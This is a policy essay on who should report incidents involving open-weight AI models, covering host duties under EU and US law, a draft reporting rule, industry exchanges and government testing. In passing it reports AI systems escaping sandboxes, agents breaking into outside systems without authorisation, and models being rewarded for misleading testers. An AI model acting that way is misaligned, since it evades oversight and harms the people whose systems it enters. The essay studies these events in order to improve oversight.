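Suppose three companies download the same open-weight model and each spends 10^21 operations on fine-tuning it. The first uses it to name recipes, the second lets it move customers' money without approval, and the third sells it as a triage tool. A compute threshold would treat all three alike and, at current levels, require none of them to report. The EU's high-risk list covers the triage tool but may well miss the payment agent, because the list is organised by purpose, not by how freely a system can act. Matias and Zhang's criteria would require the second and third companies to report, but not the first.

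Compute has practical advantages, though. A developer can estimate it before release, and only a small number of companies come near the thresholds. Use is harder for a regulator to see, and it can change without notice. A hospital might buy a tool to summarise notes, then start using the summaries to decide whom to treat first. Under a use trigger, thousands of organisations would have to work out whether they were covered, and many would get it wrong. Regulators can combine the two triggers, using compute to decide which developers must report on their models, and use to decide which suppliers and deployers must report on their systems. The EU already does roughly this, but it has no mechanism for telling a model's developer when a system built on the model fails.

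More reporters would not necessarily produce better information. A hospital that reports a harmful error may help the patient's lawyers, which gives it a reason not to look too closely for errors. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They also note that no standards exist for AI incidents. Without them, two hospitals could describe the same fault so differently that nobody would match the reports.

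Matias and Zhang's last concern is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results, can also reward it for misleading testers and investigators. They say that science has no reliable way to minimise this. If the hospital in Lyon asked its triage tool why it had rated the patient as low risk, the answer might sound convincing but be wrong. The report should therefore be based on logs of the tool's inputs and outputs, which the hospital and its supplier are most likely to have.

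## The view that hosts should report

A criminal who runs a model will not report it, and it is hard to force someone who modifies models under a pseudonym to report anything. But both often depend on a host, a company that stores or runs models for other people, and a host has a registered name and address. Supporters of a larger role for hosts argue that hosts are few, that regulators can find them, and that they still deal with users after the original developer has lost touch with those users. They do not say that hosts are to blame for incidents.

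### What each kind of host can see

The host of a weight repository has each uploaded file and can see which account uploaded it and when, how often people download it, and what they complain about. It can also see which base model the uploader says the file came from, though this statement may be missing or wrong. The *Hugging Face* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes how a security firm, Protect AI, scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code so that users can see the result before downloading. Özcan and colleagues report that this scanning has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Scanning a file can reveal malicious code, but someone has to run the model to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, too many for it to test them all thoroughly. The host also cannot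 see what people do with a model after they download it.

An inference host's machines process every prompt and output, and the host knows which account is paying. How much it can report a month later depends on what it logs, and some customers choose a host because it promises to log very little.

A compute cloud provider rents out machines, and customers install what they like on them. The provider knows who the customer is, or at least who they claim to be, and how many machines they rent and for how long, but it does not normally look inside. The load on the machines is a poor sign of misuse. AISI estimates that one of its simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Someone who rents whole machines would pay more, but their usage would still look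 like that of thousands of other customers.

As well as storing files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small web applications that anyone can build around a model and that visitors use in a browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), the watchdog AI Forensics set up its own Spaces and recorded visitors' requests. It had not advertised them as sexual tools, yet 73% of the requests were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

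AI Forensics could read these requests because it operated the Spaces. Hugging Face, which runs the underlying platform, has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain the technical limitations and the roles of Hugging Face, the Space's operator and the model's developer in preventing misuse. Legislators drafting a reporting law would need the same information, because the company that owns the machines may not be the one that can read the prompts.

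### The case for hosts

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, has worked out the role of hosts in the most detail. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) recommends spreading responsibility for open models across the companies that train, adapt, host and build on them. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) list hosts among the parties mainly responsible for setting up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. They also recommend that hosts enforce their terms of use, which can include "reporting severe cases to relevant authorities", but they give hosts only a secondary role in monitoring misuse.

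This division makes sense for a repository, which can receive a complaint and pass it on but cannot monitor how people use their downloads. Srikumar and colleagues think inference hosts should do more and monitor use directly. Their recommendations came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. GitHub is a repository, so the recommendations would apply to at least one of the organisations involved.

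Tse and colleagues go further, calling hosting platforms the places "where oversight actually happens" after release. They expect distribution platforms and deployers to take over identity checks and usage monitoring once the developer no longer controls access. For models in their middle risk category, they would allow release only if both hosting platforms and developers put safeguards in place. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives two practical reasons to involve repositories. Halting downloads slows a model's spread even though it cannot undo the release, and the main barrier to tools for tracing models is likely to be getting distribution platforms to build them in.

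None of these works includes a draft of a legal duty to report, but they support one. A host holds modified versions of many developers' models. If one account removes the safeguards from models by Z.ai, Moonshot and Meta in the same week, each developer might notice only its own case, but the host could see all three. A host also has less reason than a developer to protect any one model's reputation, although it has its own reputation to protect.

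There is some evidence that a large repository can investigate and disclose an incident quickly. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week that it detected the July break-in. By then it had checked whether the intruder had tampered with public models and found no evidence of this. If an intruder did replace a popular model's files with a sabotaged version, the repository would be well placed to discover it first, but neither the EU's incident rules for models nor the American state laws would require it to report as a host. However, Hugging Face was the victim in July, which gave it a strong reason to investigate. A host would have less reason to investigate a stranger's complaint about somebody else's fine-tune.

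### Duties that hosts already have

Hosts already have legal duties concerning illegal content, dangerous products and child sexual abuse material. The EU rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries, and the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR).

| Rule | When it applies | What it means for the host |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 6 | The host learns of illegal content | It must act quickly to remove or block the content, or it loses its protection from liability |
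| DSA, Article 8 | Always | Nobody may impose a general obligation on it to monitor what it stores |
| DSA, Article 16 | Anyone reports content as illegal | It must provide an electronic channel for such notices, decide on them and tell the sender the result |
| DSA, Article 18 | It learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety | It must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities |
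| GPSR, Article 22 | An online marketplace learns that a product sold through it has caused a serious accident | It must notify the authorities and the manufacturer |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A (US) | The provider has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | It must report to a national clearing house |

In 2023 it was unclear how far the DSA helped with AI models. Gorwa and Veale (2023) argued in *Moderating model marketplaces* that neither platform law nor AI law properly covered sites like Hugging Face. A model can contain illegal content, they wrote, but it is also a tool with many uses, and platform law mainly deals with content. The position of repositories has since become clearer. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission pointed to the DSA as well as the AI Act when it examined AI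 Forensics' findings in July 2026. Hugging Face's policy refers EU users to the DSA's procedure for settling disputes out of court, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

The DSA's recitals name cloud computing as an example of hosting, so compute clouds are probably covered too. Inference hosts, which have the best view of misuse, may be the least clearly covered. The Act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request, and a company that receives a prompt, returns an answer and deletes both hardly stores anything.

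Under Articles 6 and 16, a notice gives the host legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host could do this fairly easily for an abusive image on a model's page, but it would be much harder for a fine-tune that writes good phishing emails, because the file itself usually breaks no law, however it is later used. The host would have to answer a complaint about the fine-tune, but it could leave the model up and tell no authority.

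Article 18 is the closest thing in European law to an incident-reporting duty for hosts. It applies when a host suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the hosted content is legal, and the host must hand over all the relevant information it has. If a repository received evidence that someone was using one of its models to plan a poisoning, it would have to tell the police. It would probably also have to report an attack that had closed a hospital's emergency department. It would not have to report an attacker who had emptied a company's bank account, because no one would be in physical danger. Article 18 also does not require the host to inform the AI Office or the model's developer, so the police might learn of a dangerous model while AI regulators do not.

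Article 22 of the GPSR probably does not apply to model repositories. It covers marketplaces where consumers buy products from traders, and a free download is not a sale. It is also unclear whether model weights count as a product under the GPSR, which protects consumers' health and safety, not companies' networks. But the article's reporting rule is worth copying. A marketplace that hears of a serious accident must tell both the authorities and the manufacturer, whereas the AI Act's reporting chain for high-risk systems has no step for notifying the original developer.

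Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. Providers do not have to monitor users or search for such material. They must keep the contents of a report for a year, and a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

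This duty would cover an abusive picture in a dataset or in a Space's saved output, once someone at the company knew about it. It would probably not cover a model fine-tuned to produce such pictures. Model weights are not stored pictures, so it would seem strained for a prosecutor to argue that they meet the law's definition of a "visual depiction," which includes data that can be converted into an image. This gap is serious because Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

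### What repositories promise

Hugging Face's first well-known dispute over a model arose in 2022, when it had no content policy that covered the case. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher, had trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board and let it post there over 30,000 times. He had also uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but was at first willing to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to use. Staff eventually blocked it, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

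Hugging Face now has written rules that prohibit sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* record, from August 2026, the company may suspend or close accounts. It can also restrict machine-learning content that does not clearly fall into a prohibited category, deciding case by case, though ConductAtlas notes that the clause does not define the criteria or the process. The terms of service let the company remove content at its sole discretion. eSafety's guide links to a page for reporting violations, and people can send copyright complaints by email. Hugging Face also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

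These promises cover actions on the site, such as removing a model or closing an account, whereas an incident report would describe events elsewhere to an authority. The policy also treats reports as "Community Content", subject to the same rules as other posts, so a company that has just suffered an attack might want a more discreet channel.

Enforcement has often followed reports by journalists and researchers. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes users who had uploaded many models for making fake pornography of celebrities and whose accounts were still active when the article appeared. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company's team was always working to identify such content, and she encouraged people to report it. In July 2026, AI Forensics found signs of output moderation in only 3% of the Hugging Face Spaces it audited.

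A complaint about a model can also go to several authorities at once. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that after AI Forensics published its findings, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, to Pharos (the French police service for reporting illegal content online) and to Arcom, the media regulator. An ordinary victim may not know which authority to contact.

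### A draft host duty

Existing laws contain most of what a reporting duty for hosts would need. The following draft takes its trigger largely from the DSA, its second recipient from the GPSR, its record-keeping from the American law on abuse material, and its deadlines from New York's RAISE Act.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The host receives credible notice, or finds out for itself, that a particular model on its service contributed to a serious incident or a serious cybersecurity breach |
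| Content | The facts the host already holds about the model, the account and the harm, and any action it has taken |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk |
| Recipient | One AI authority, with the technical part copied to the original developer |
| Protection | No liability for reporting in good faith, and the report is not an admission of fault |

The most important choice is what triggers the duty to report. Hosts would forward thousands of useless complaints if every one counted, but almost none if they had to wait for proof. The duty could instead apply to credible notices, meaning those that identify the model, describe the harm and include evidence that a competent person could check in a day or two. The best way to identify a model is by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Hosts would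 have no duty to search for incidents, in line with Article 8 and the American law.

A repository would report the hash, the upload date, the account details, the declared base model, download figures, earlier complaints and any identical files elsewhere on its site. An inference host would report the account and the times of the relevant requests. It would preserve any prompts it still had but hand them over only under a legal order. A compute cloud would report the customer and the machines they rented. 72 hours should be enough because none of them would have to explain why the model behaved as it did. All would have to keep the relevant files and records for a year, because deleting a model's page might also delete the evidence.

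In the EU, the host could report to the AI Office. If a person's life were at risk, the host would also have to inform the police, as Article 18 already requires. The copy sent to the developer would leave out the victim's name and the customer's details. American law already shields providers from most claims over reports of abuse material, unless they act with malice or commit similar misconduct, and a host duty could include the same protection. The rules should also penalise people who knowingly send false notices, since a rival developer might be tempted to do so.

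### A notice about a fine-tune

Suppose an attacker encrypts the records of a Danish haulage company in May 2027. The company's investigators obtain the contents of a server the attacker had rented and find a model file, along with logs in which the model plans the attack. The file's hash matches a fine-tune on a public repository. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June, the company sends the repository the hash and an extract from the logs.

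The repository can confirm the match within minutes. It finds that a new account uploaded the fine-tune in March, people have downloaded it 4,100 times, two other accounts offer identical files, and someone complained about it in April. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 June to report. It cannot tell which of the 4,100 downloads, if any, was the attacker's, because the attacker could have copied the file from somewhere else.

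Under current law, the repository would not have to report any of this. Article 18 would not apply because nobody's life was in danger. If the company claimed in its notice that the model was illegal, the repository would have to answer, but it could reply that the model was legal.

Under the draft, the AI Office would learn that one particular fine-tune had helped in a real attack and that two more accounts were offering it. The base model's developer would also learn this from its copy of the report, and might never have found out otherwise. If the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice and its model belonged in the systemic-risk tier, receiving the copy on 10 June would mean it had to file its own report by 15 June.

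The compute cloud that rented out the server could look up the customer once it had the server's address and the investigators' evidence. It could then suspend the account and preserve the disks of any other machines the customer was renting. Even if the customer had given a false name, the payment records could help the police.

If the attacker had used an inference host instead, the host might still have the prompts, which might mention other companies the attacker planned to target. An early report from the host could then prevent a second attack, which a repository's report is less likely to do.

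If the company's notice had contained only a newspaper article that blamed "AI", the repository would have had no model to check and nothing to report. Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox would not have triggered the duty to report either, because it was at most a near miss. Hugging Face could have reported it voluntarily, with the same legal protection.

### Copies elsewhere and over-removal

People can avoid hosts that report by sharing models through torrents, which pass files directly between users without a central host, or by uploading copies to other sites. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised an archiving effort, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

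This objection is stronger against a duty to remove models than against a duty to report them. The archive defeated Civitai's ban, but the models moved to another repository, which could also have reported on them. A report about a fine-tune remains true after the fine-tune is copied, and the file's hash helps other hosts find identical copies. Torrents are harder because no company is responsible for them. But a torrent only delivers the file, and anyone running a very large model may still need a cloud provider, which could report it. The objection does hold for small models that run on a home computer.

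A reporting duty could also lead hosts to remove too many models. A host that has just told a regulator about a model may delete it to be safe, even if thousands of people use it for legitimate work. Hosts' decisions are already hard to predict. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported one case in which Hugging Face treated models of two political leaders differently. ConductAtlas notes that the DSA may require explanations and appeals that a "sole discretion" clause does not include.

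The law could reduce this risk by separating reporting from removal. A host that reported a model would be free to leave it up, perhaps with a warning, and the report alone would not count as knowledge of illegal content under Article 6 of the DSA. If the host did remove the model, the DSA would normally require it to give the uploader its reasons. Some hosts would still remove a model first and explain afterward, because a dispute with a regulator is rarely worthwhile over a model that earns them nothing.

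Checking models before upload would cause more disruption than reporting after an incident. Srikumar and colleagues discuss such reviews as an option for some models, but warn that they are hard to combine with the constant small updates of software development and could turn a neutral host into a publisher. The draft duty avoids these problems because it applies only after an incident.

### Cost, privacy and offline use

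Universities and volunteer groups also host models, and they may have no legal staff. The DSA's Articles 16 and 18 already apply to hosts of every size, so a small host should have some way of receiving complaints. For most, writing reports would take less work than reading complaints. A volunteer-run repository that received 200 complaints a year, five of them credible, could complete five short forms in a few days but would first have to read all 200 complaints. Srikumar and colleagues suggest structured forms to help hosts handle complaints at scale. Requiring a hash and evidence of harm would filter out many weak complaints. Lawmakers could also give non-profit hosts a week to report instead of 72 hours, except when someone's life is at risk.

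Privacy is a harder problem, especially at inference hosts. A law firm or clinic that wants to keep its data private may run an open-weight model through a host that promises not to store prompts. A duty to store every prompt for possible reports would break that promise for everyone to catch a few offenders. Srikumar and colleagues make a comparison with encrypted messaging, where studies have found that companies can often tackle abuse without reading messages. An inference host could similarly report account details and request times without handing over prompts.

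But a strict duty would give hosts, like developers, a reason to know less, which they could do by keeping fewer logs. Lawmakers could require inference hosts to keep basic account and billing records for a fixed period while leaving them free to delete prompts. Those records would not show the model's output, but they would usually let investigators find the customer. Requiring hosts to search could also make the evidence harder to use at trial in the United States, because a court might treat a compelled search as the government's own.

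The last objection is that hosts know nothing about offline use. Srikumar and colleagues largely accept this, and add that enforcement relies on user accounts, so it works better against people who upload models than against those who download them. A repository could require everyone to log in before downloading, but a list of 4,100 names would not show who had committed the crime, and it would record what thousands of innocent people had downloaded.

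When a model is used offline, the repository hosting it can report only what others tell it. The Danish company could identify the fine-tune because its investigators had the attacker's server. Most victims will not have such evidence, so they will not know which host to notify.

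## The view that public bodies should collect reports without new duties on open models

On this view, governments should collect reports from anyone willing to give them and test released models themselves, while the developers and hosts of open-weight models keep only their existing duties. A victim who does not know which host to notify can still tell a public body what happened. These positions are compatible, but few people defend all of them. Open-weight advocates mostly write about restrictions on release, and researchers who design public reporting systems do not necessarily oppose duties on companies.

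### Why new duties might achieve little

The parties a law can most easily reach often know the least, because a developer can't see how its open model is used after release and a repository mostly knows what others tell it. Frontier announced K3's escape, AI Forensics documented what visitors ask of Hugging Face's Spaces, and outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. No AI law required any of them to report what they found. If Moonshot had been required to report the escape, it could at best have repeated what Frontier had posted.

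Two proposals for incident reporting don't depend on the developer noticing a problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident, and it counts near misses as incidents. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends adverse event reporting of the kind long used in healthcare and transport, because many AI risks depend on context and may appear only after deployment.

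New duties could also discourage open release. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has since gained more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they oppose "premature restrictions", arguing that open models let many researchers look for faults, increase competition and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the hardware that people use to run these models.

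The letter does not mention incident reporting, so it is poor evidence that its signatories would oppose a duty to report. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would require someone to collect evidence of those harms. The earlier *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) goes further, recommending that good practice stay voluntary and that open-source development not be regulated at all, because legal uncertainty could suppress a fragile ecosystem.

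So far there is little sign that a reporting duty deters developers from releasing open weights. Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which all publish open weights, signed the EU Code. Meta refused to sign but has since returned to open releases. A small laboratory might react differently from these large companies, though the compute thresholds exempt most small laboratories. A duty to monitor strangers' copies would deter developers much more, because none of them could comply with it.

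### Marginal risk and what a report can measure

Much of the case against special rules for open models comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024). Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. They found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse and asked for more empirical work. Their argument is about how to assess open models and does not settle who should report incidents.

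Marginal harm, the harm a model adds to what would have happened without it, affects how to read the reports. If fraudsters who deceive 100 people a month with closed models and old email templates switch to an open-weight model and deceive 110, the open model is involved in all 110 cases but has added only 10. An authority that only counted reports would overstate the marginal harm elevenfold, but without any reports it could not estimate that harm either.

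Kapoor and colleagues gave automated vulnerability detection as a case where marginal risk was low, though they expected such judgements to change as models and defences developed. This judgement has not held up well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. The NTIA had also warned in 2024 against misusing the marginal-risk argument, because the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

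### Databases and public channels

The OECD's incident monitor requires nothing from developers. Software builds its entries from press articles, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. The entry on K3 records a near miss that neither the EU Code nor California's law required anyone to report, which is an advantage. But the entry places the American firm's test in the UK, probably because the sandbox software was AISI's, and presents the escape as fact without mentioning AISI's objections. It sorts the event by industry, business function and type of task, but none of these categories records which version of the model was involved or who was running it.

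The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a link to a published account, and editors decide whether to add it. A person is more likely than software to notice that two articles disagree, but both collections depend on published accounts. A confidential public channel, such as California's, can also receive reports of incidents that no newspaper has covered.

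Such a channel needs more than one procedure for handling reports. A post on the OECD's AI policy site recommends compatible but separate procedures for safety and security reports, with a clear way to move a report from one to the other. A hospital's complaint that an open-weight model gave wrong drug doses could circulate widely, but detailed instructions for making the model write malware would help attackers for as long as copies of the model survive.

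### The industry's own exchange

Open-weight advocates have drafted their own reporting scheme. In July 2026, Nvidia and others launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* lists finding remedies for vulnerabilities and disclosing them among the alliance's aims. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and recommend controls. It would treat open and closed models alike.

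Members would agree to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no authorisation. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines.

| Step | Deadline |
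|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible; 72 hours for customers after a credible data exposure |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on remedies | 90 days |

These triggers are much broader than California's. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would clearly have qualified, and K3's escape might have counted as a near miss. Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent uses its tools, resembles an aircraft's flight recorder. This suits open-weight models because whoever runs the agent has the harness, so the evidence exists even if the developer is in another country. Attackers' agents also have harnesses, but SAFE would not cover them because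 attackers will not join.

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's voluntary and confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. That system operates alongside a legal duty for American aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA. SAFE has no formal protection of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value when participants fear exposure.

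SAFE is also not a public body. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so a regulator would have no power to direct an inquiry. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the scheme as a request for comments. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

### Government tests as a substitute for reports

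Public testers can learn some things without waiting for a report. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the tests. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

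Defenders could therefore know, before anyone downloaded K3, that it could attack a small, weakly defended network if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They could have learned this from incident reports only after an attack.

But the institutes test a model's capabilities without observing how people use it. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge that their simulated network had no active defenders and a deliberately built-in route for the attacker. Their results cannot show how many criminals use K3, whom they target, or whether they prefer a retrained version. The institutes could test a few popular modified versions, but could hardly test the thousands on public repositories.

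When testing can start also depends on the developer. Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, so the institutes could test it before the weights were out. When a developer publishes weights without a preview, as Mistral did when it released Mixtral 8x7B as a torrent, testers get access at the same time as everyone else.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Counting from 16 July, the assessment of K3 would have been due on 19 July, four days before AISI and CAISI produced a preliminary one. CNAS also proposes government alerts about these systems and a centre for sharing information on AI threats, which could add reports from the field. This work requires staff, and Democrats on the House Select Committee on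 the CCP have asked how the government will measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models "while CAISI lacks a permanent director".

### What became of the NTIA's plan

The fullest official version of this view dates from July 2024, when the NTIA advised the American government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for the time being. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks had grown enough. For each risk, it would track leading indicators, such as how quickly open models were catching up with closed ones, and keep a list of possible responses. The agency admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many risks. It also wanted officials to compel audits and transparency where appropriate, rather than rely entirely on volunteers.

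The government has carried out parts of the NTIA's plan. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that led to the report, but the institute that the NTIA expected to test leading models still exists, now called CAISI, and its tests include open models. In June 2026 another executive order set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University, writing in Tech Policy Press, says this review apparently excludes open-weight models, which the NTIA wanted the government to monitor. The government does not seem to have published the planned set of indicators and thresholds.

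The plan also assumed there would be time to act. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best within that period, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove the ability from circulation. If the comparison between Z.ai's model and Mythos Preview is right, that period lasted about five months for cyberattacks. SAFE's 90-day report on remedies would arrive after more than half of it had passed, and an annual summary like California's could arrive after it had ended.

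This strengthens one argument for the view, which is that reports about closed models can warn of what open models will soon do. Developers of closed models have the logs needed to write these reports. A regulator that read OpenAI's account of its July breakout carefully would have had reason to expect something similar from an open model, even if Moonshot never reported anything.

### The case for including open models in government review

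MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but wants the government's risk review to include them and Congress to make such reviews compulsory. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached and altered an outside company's systems during testing, and he argues that a later version needs the same scrutiny even if Meta publishes its weights. People can strip safeguards from open models and weaken those of closed ones, but he sees neither as a reason to leave safeguards out. If a model failed its review, the government could order American repositories and cloud companies not to offer it. Some copies would survive, but ordinary businesses would avoid them.

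Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar position in his reply to the industry letter. ComplexDiscovery reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the claim that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* newsletter gives a reason to doubt that claim: an advanced model might help scientists develop a vaccine against an engineered disease, but many people would die before it was ready.

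Supporters of voluntary collection can accept much of this. A developer still controls its model during a review before release, but not the copies that a reporting duty would cover. But the review would still be a new duty, and the K3 case shows only that public institutes can manage without such a duty when the developer offers a preview.

The House committees' report of November 2026 raises a different problem for this view. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. The committees found that much of the American economy's use of such models is hard to track, since a company can download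 a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. If that product fails, a customer can report the failure but cannot identify the model, so a public database would record only a faulty product.

The report's other main example is more favourable to voluntary collection. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The public learned the developer's name within weeks, apparently without a report from DeepSeek. But unlike most victims, large banks can pay for thorough investigations and attract heavy press coverage.

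### Incidents that nobody publicises

These gaps in coverage can distort policy. Suppose open and closed models each contribute to 100 serious incidents in a year. Journalists uncover 10 of each, and closed developers disclose another 30 from their logs. A press-based database would then show 40 incidents with closed models and 10 with open ones. Anyone using it to assess marginal risk would find little evidence of harm from open models, largely because nobody had kept logs of their use.

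Regulators could narrow this gap without placing any duty on open-weight developers. Banks, hospitals and listed companies already have to report many breaches. The forms could ask whether AI was involved, which model, and how the victim knows. Many victims would not know the model, but officials would at least learn how often that happens and hear from victims that never appear in the press.

Conscientious companies are also more likely to disclose voluntarily. If California's complaint against OpenAI is right, the public had heard of at most a third of the escapes by OpenAI's agents, even though the company kept unusually good records. Confidentiality and legal protection might raise that share, but they would do little to persuade a company to report facts it expects to be embarrassing.

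Supporters can reply that a voluntary system loses less by not compelling open-weight developers to report, because they have fewer records to withhold. That is true for copies run by other people, but the developer still has its own safety tests, logs from any service it runs and complaints it has received, and a public body may have no other source for them. Requiring the developer to report serious incidents it already knows about would add little work and would not require it to monitor anyone.

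## Whether anyone can tell that an open-weight model was involved

Before anyone can report an incident with an open-weight model, somebody has to link the event to the model. They have to work out that AI was involved, which base model it was, and which version, since thousands of people may have altered the base model. An authority that knows only that AI was involved can count the event. If it also knows the base model, it can question the developer. It needs to know the version to find out whether somebody had removed the safeguards and whether a repository still offers the file.

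After an accident, all three are usually easy. The hospital in Lyon knows it uses a triage tool, and the tool's supplier knows which weights it runs. All three are much harder in cases of attacks, fraud, or products that contain a renamed model. What investigators can infer then depends on whether they have text the model produced, a running copy they can query, or the weights file itself.

### Signs that AI was involved

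The British government attributed the attack on its Department for Work and Pensions to AI because of the speed and nature of the activity. Such judgements may well be right, but they don't distinguish open models from closed ones, since OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face with similar speed.

Software that tries to tell AI text from human text is inexact and often unreliable, according to Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Companies that serve closed models can label their output with watermarks or metadata, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open weights can strip the labels, which complicates attribution after an incident. A missing label therefore doesn't show whether a model was involved.

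### Watermarks in text

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding words pick out a "green list", perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary, and the software slightly raises the scores of the tokens on it. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of

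√(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1.

A text with 90 green tokens would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely to be luck.

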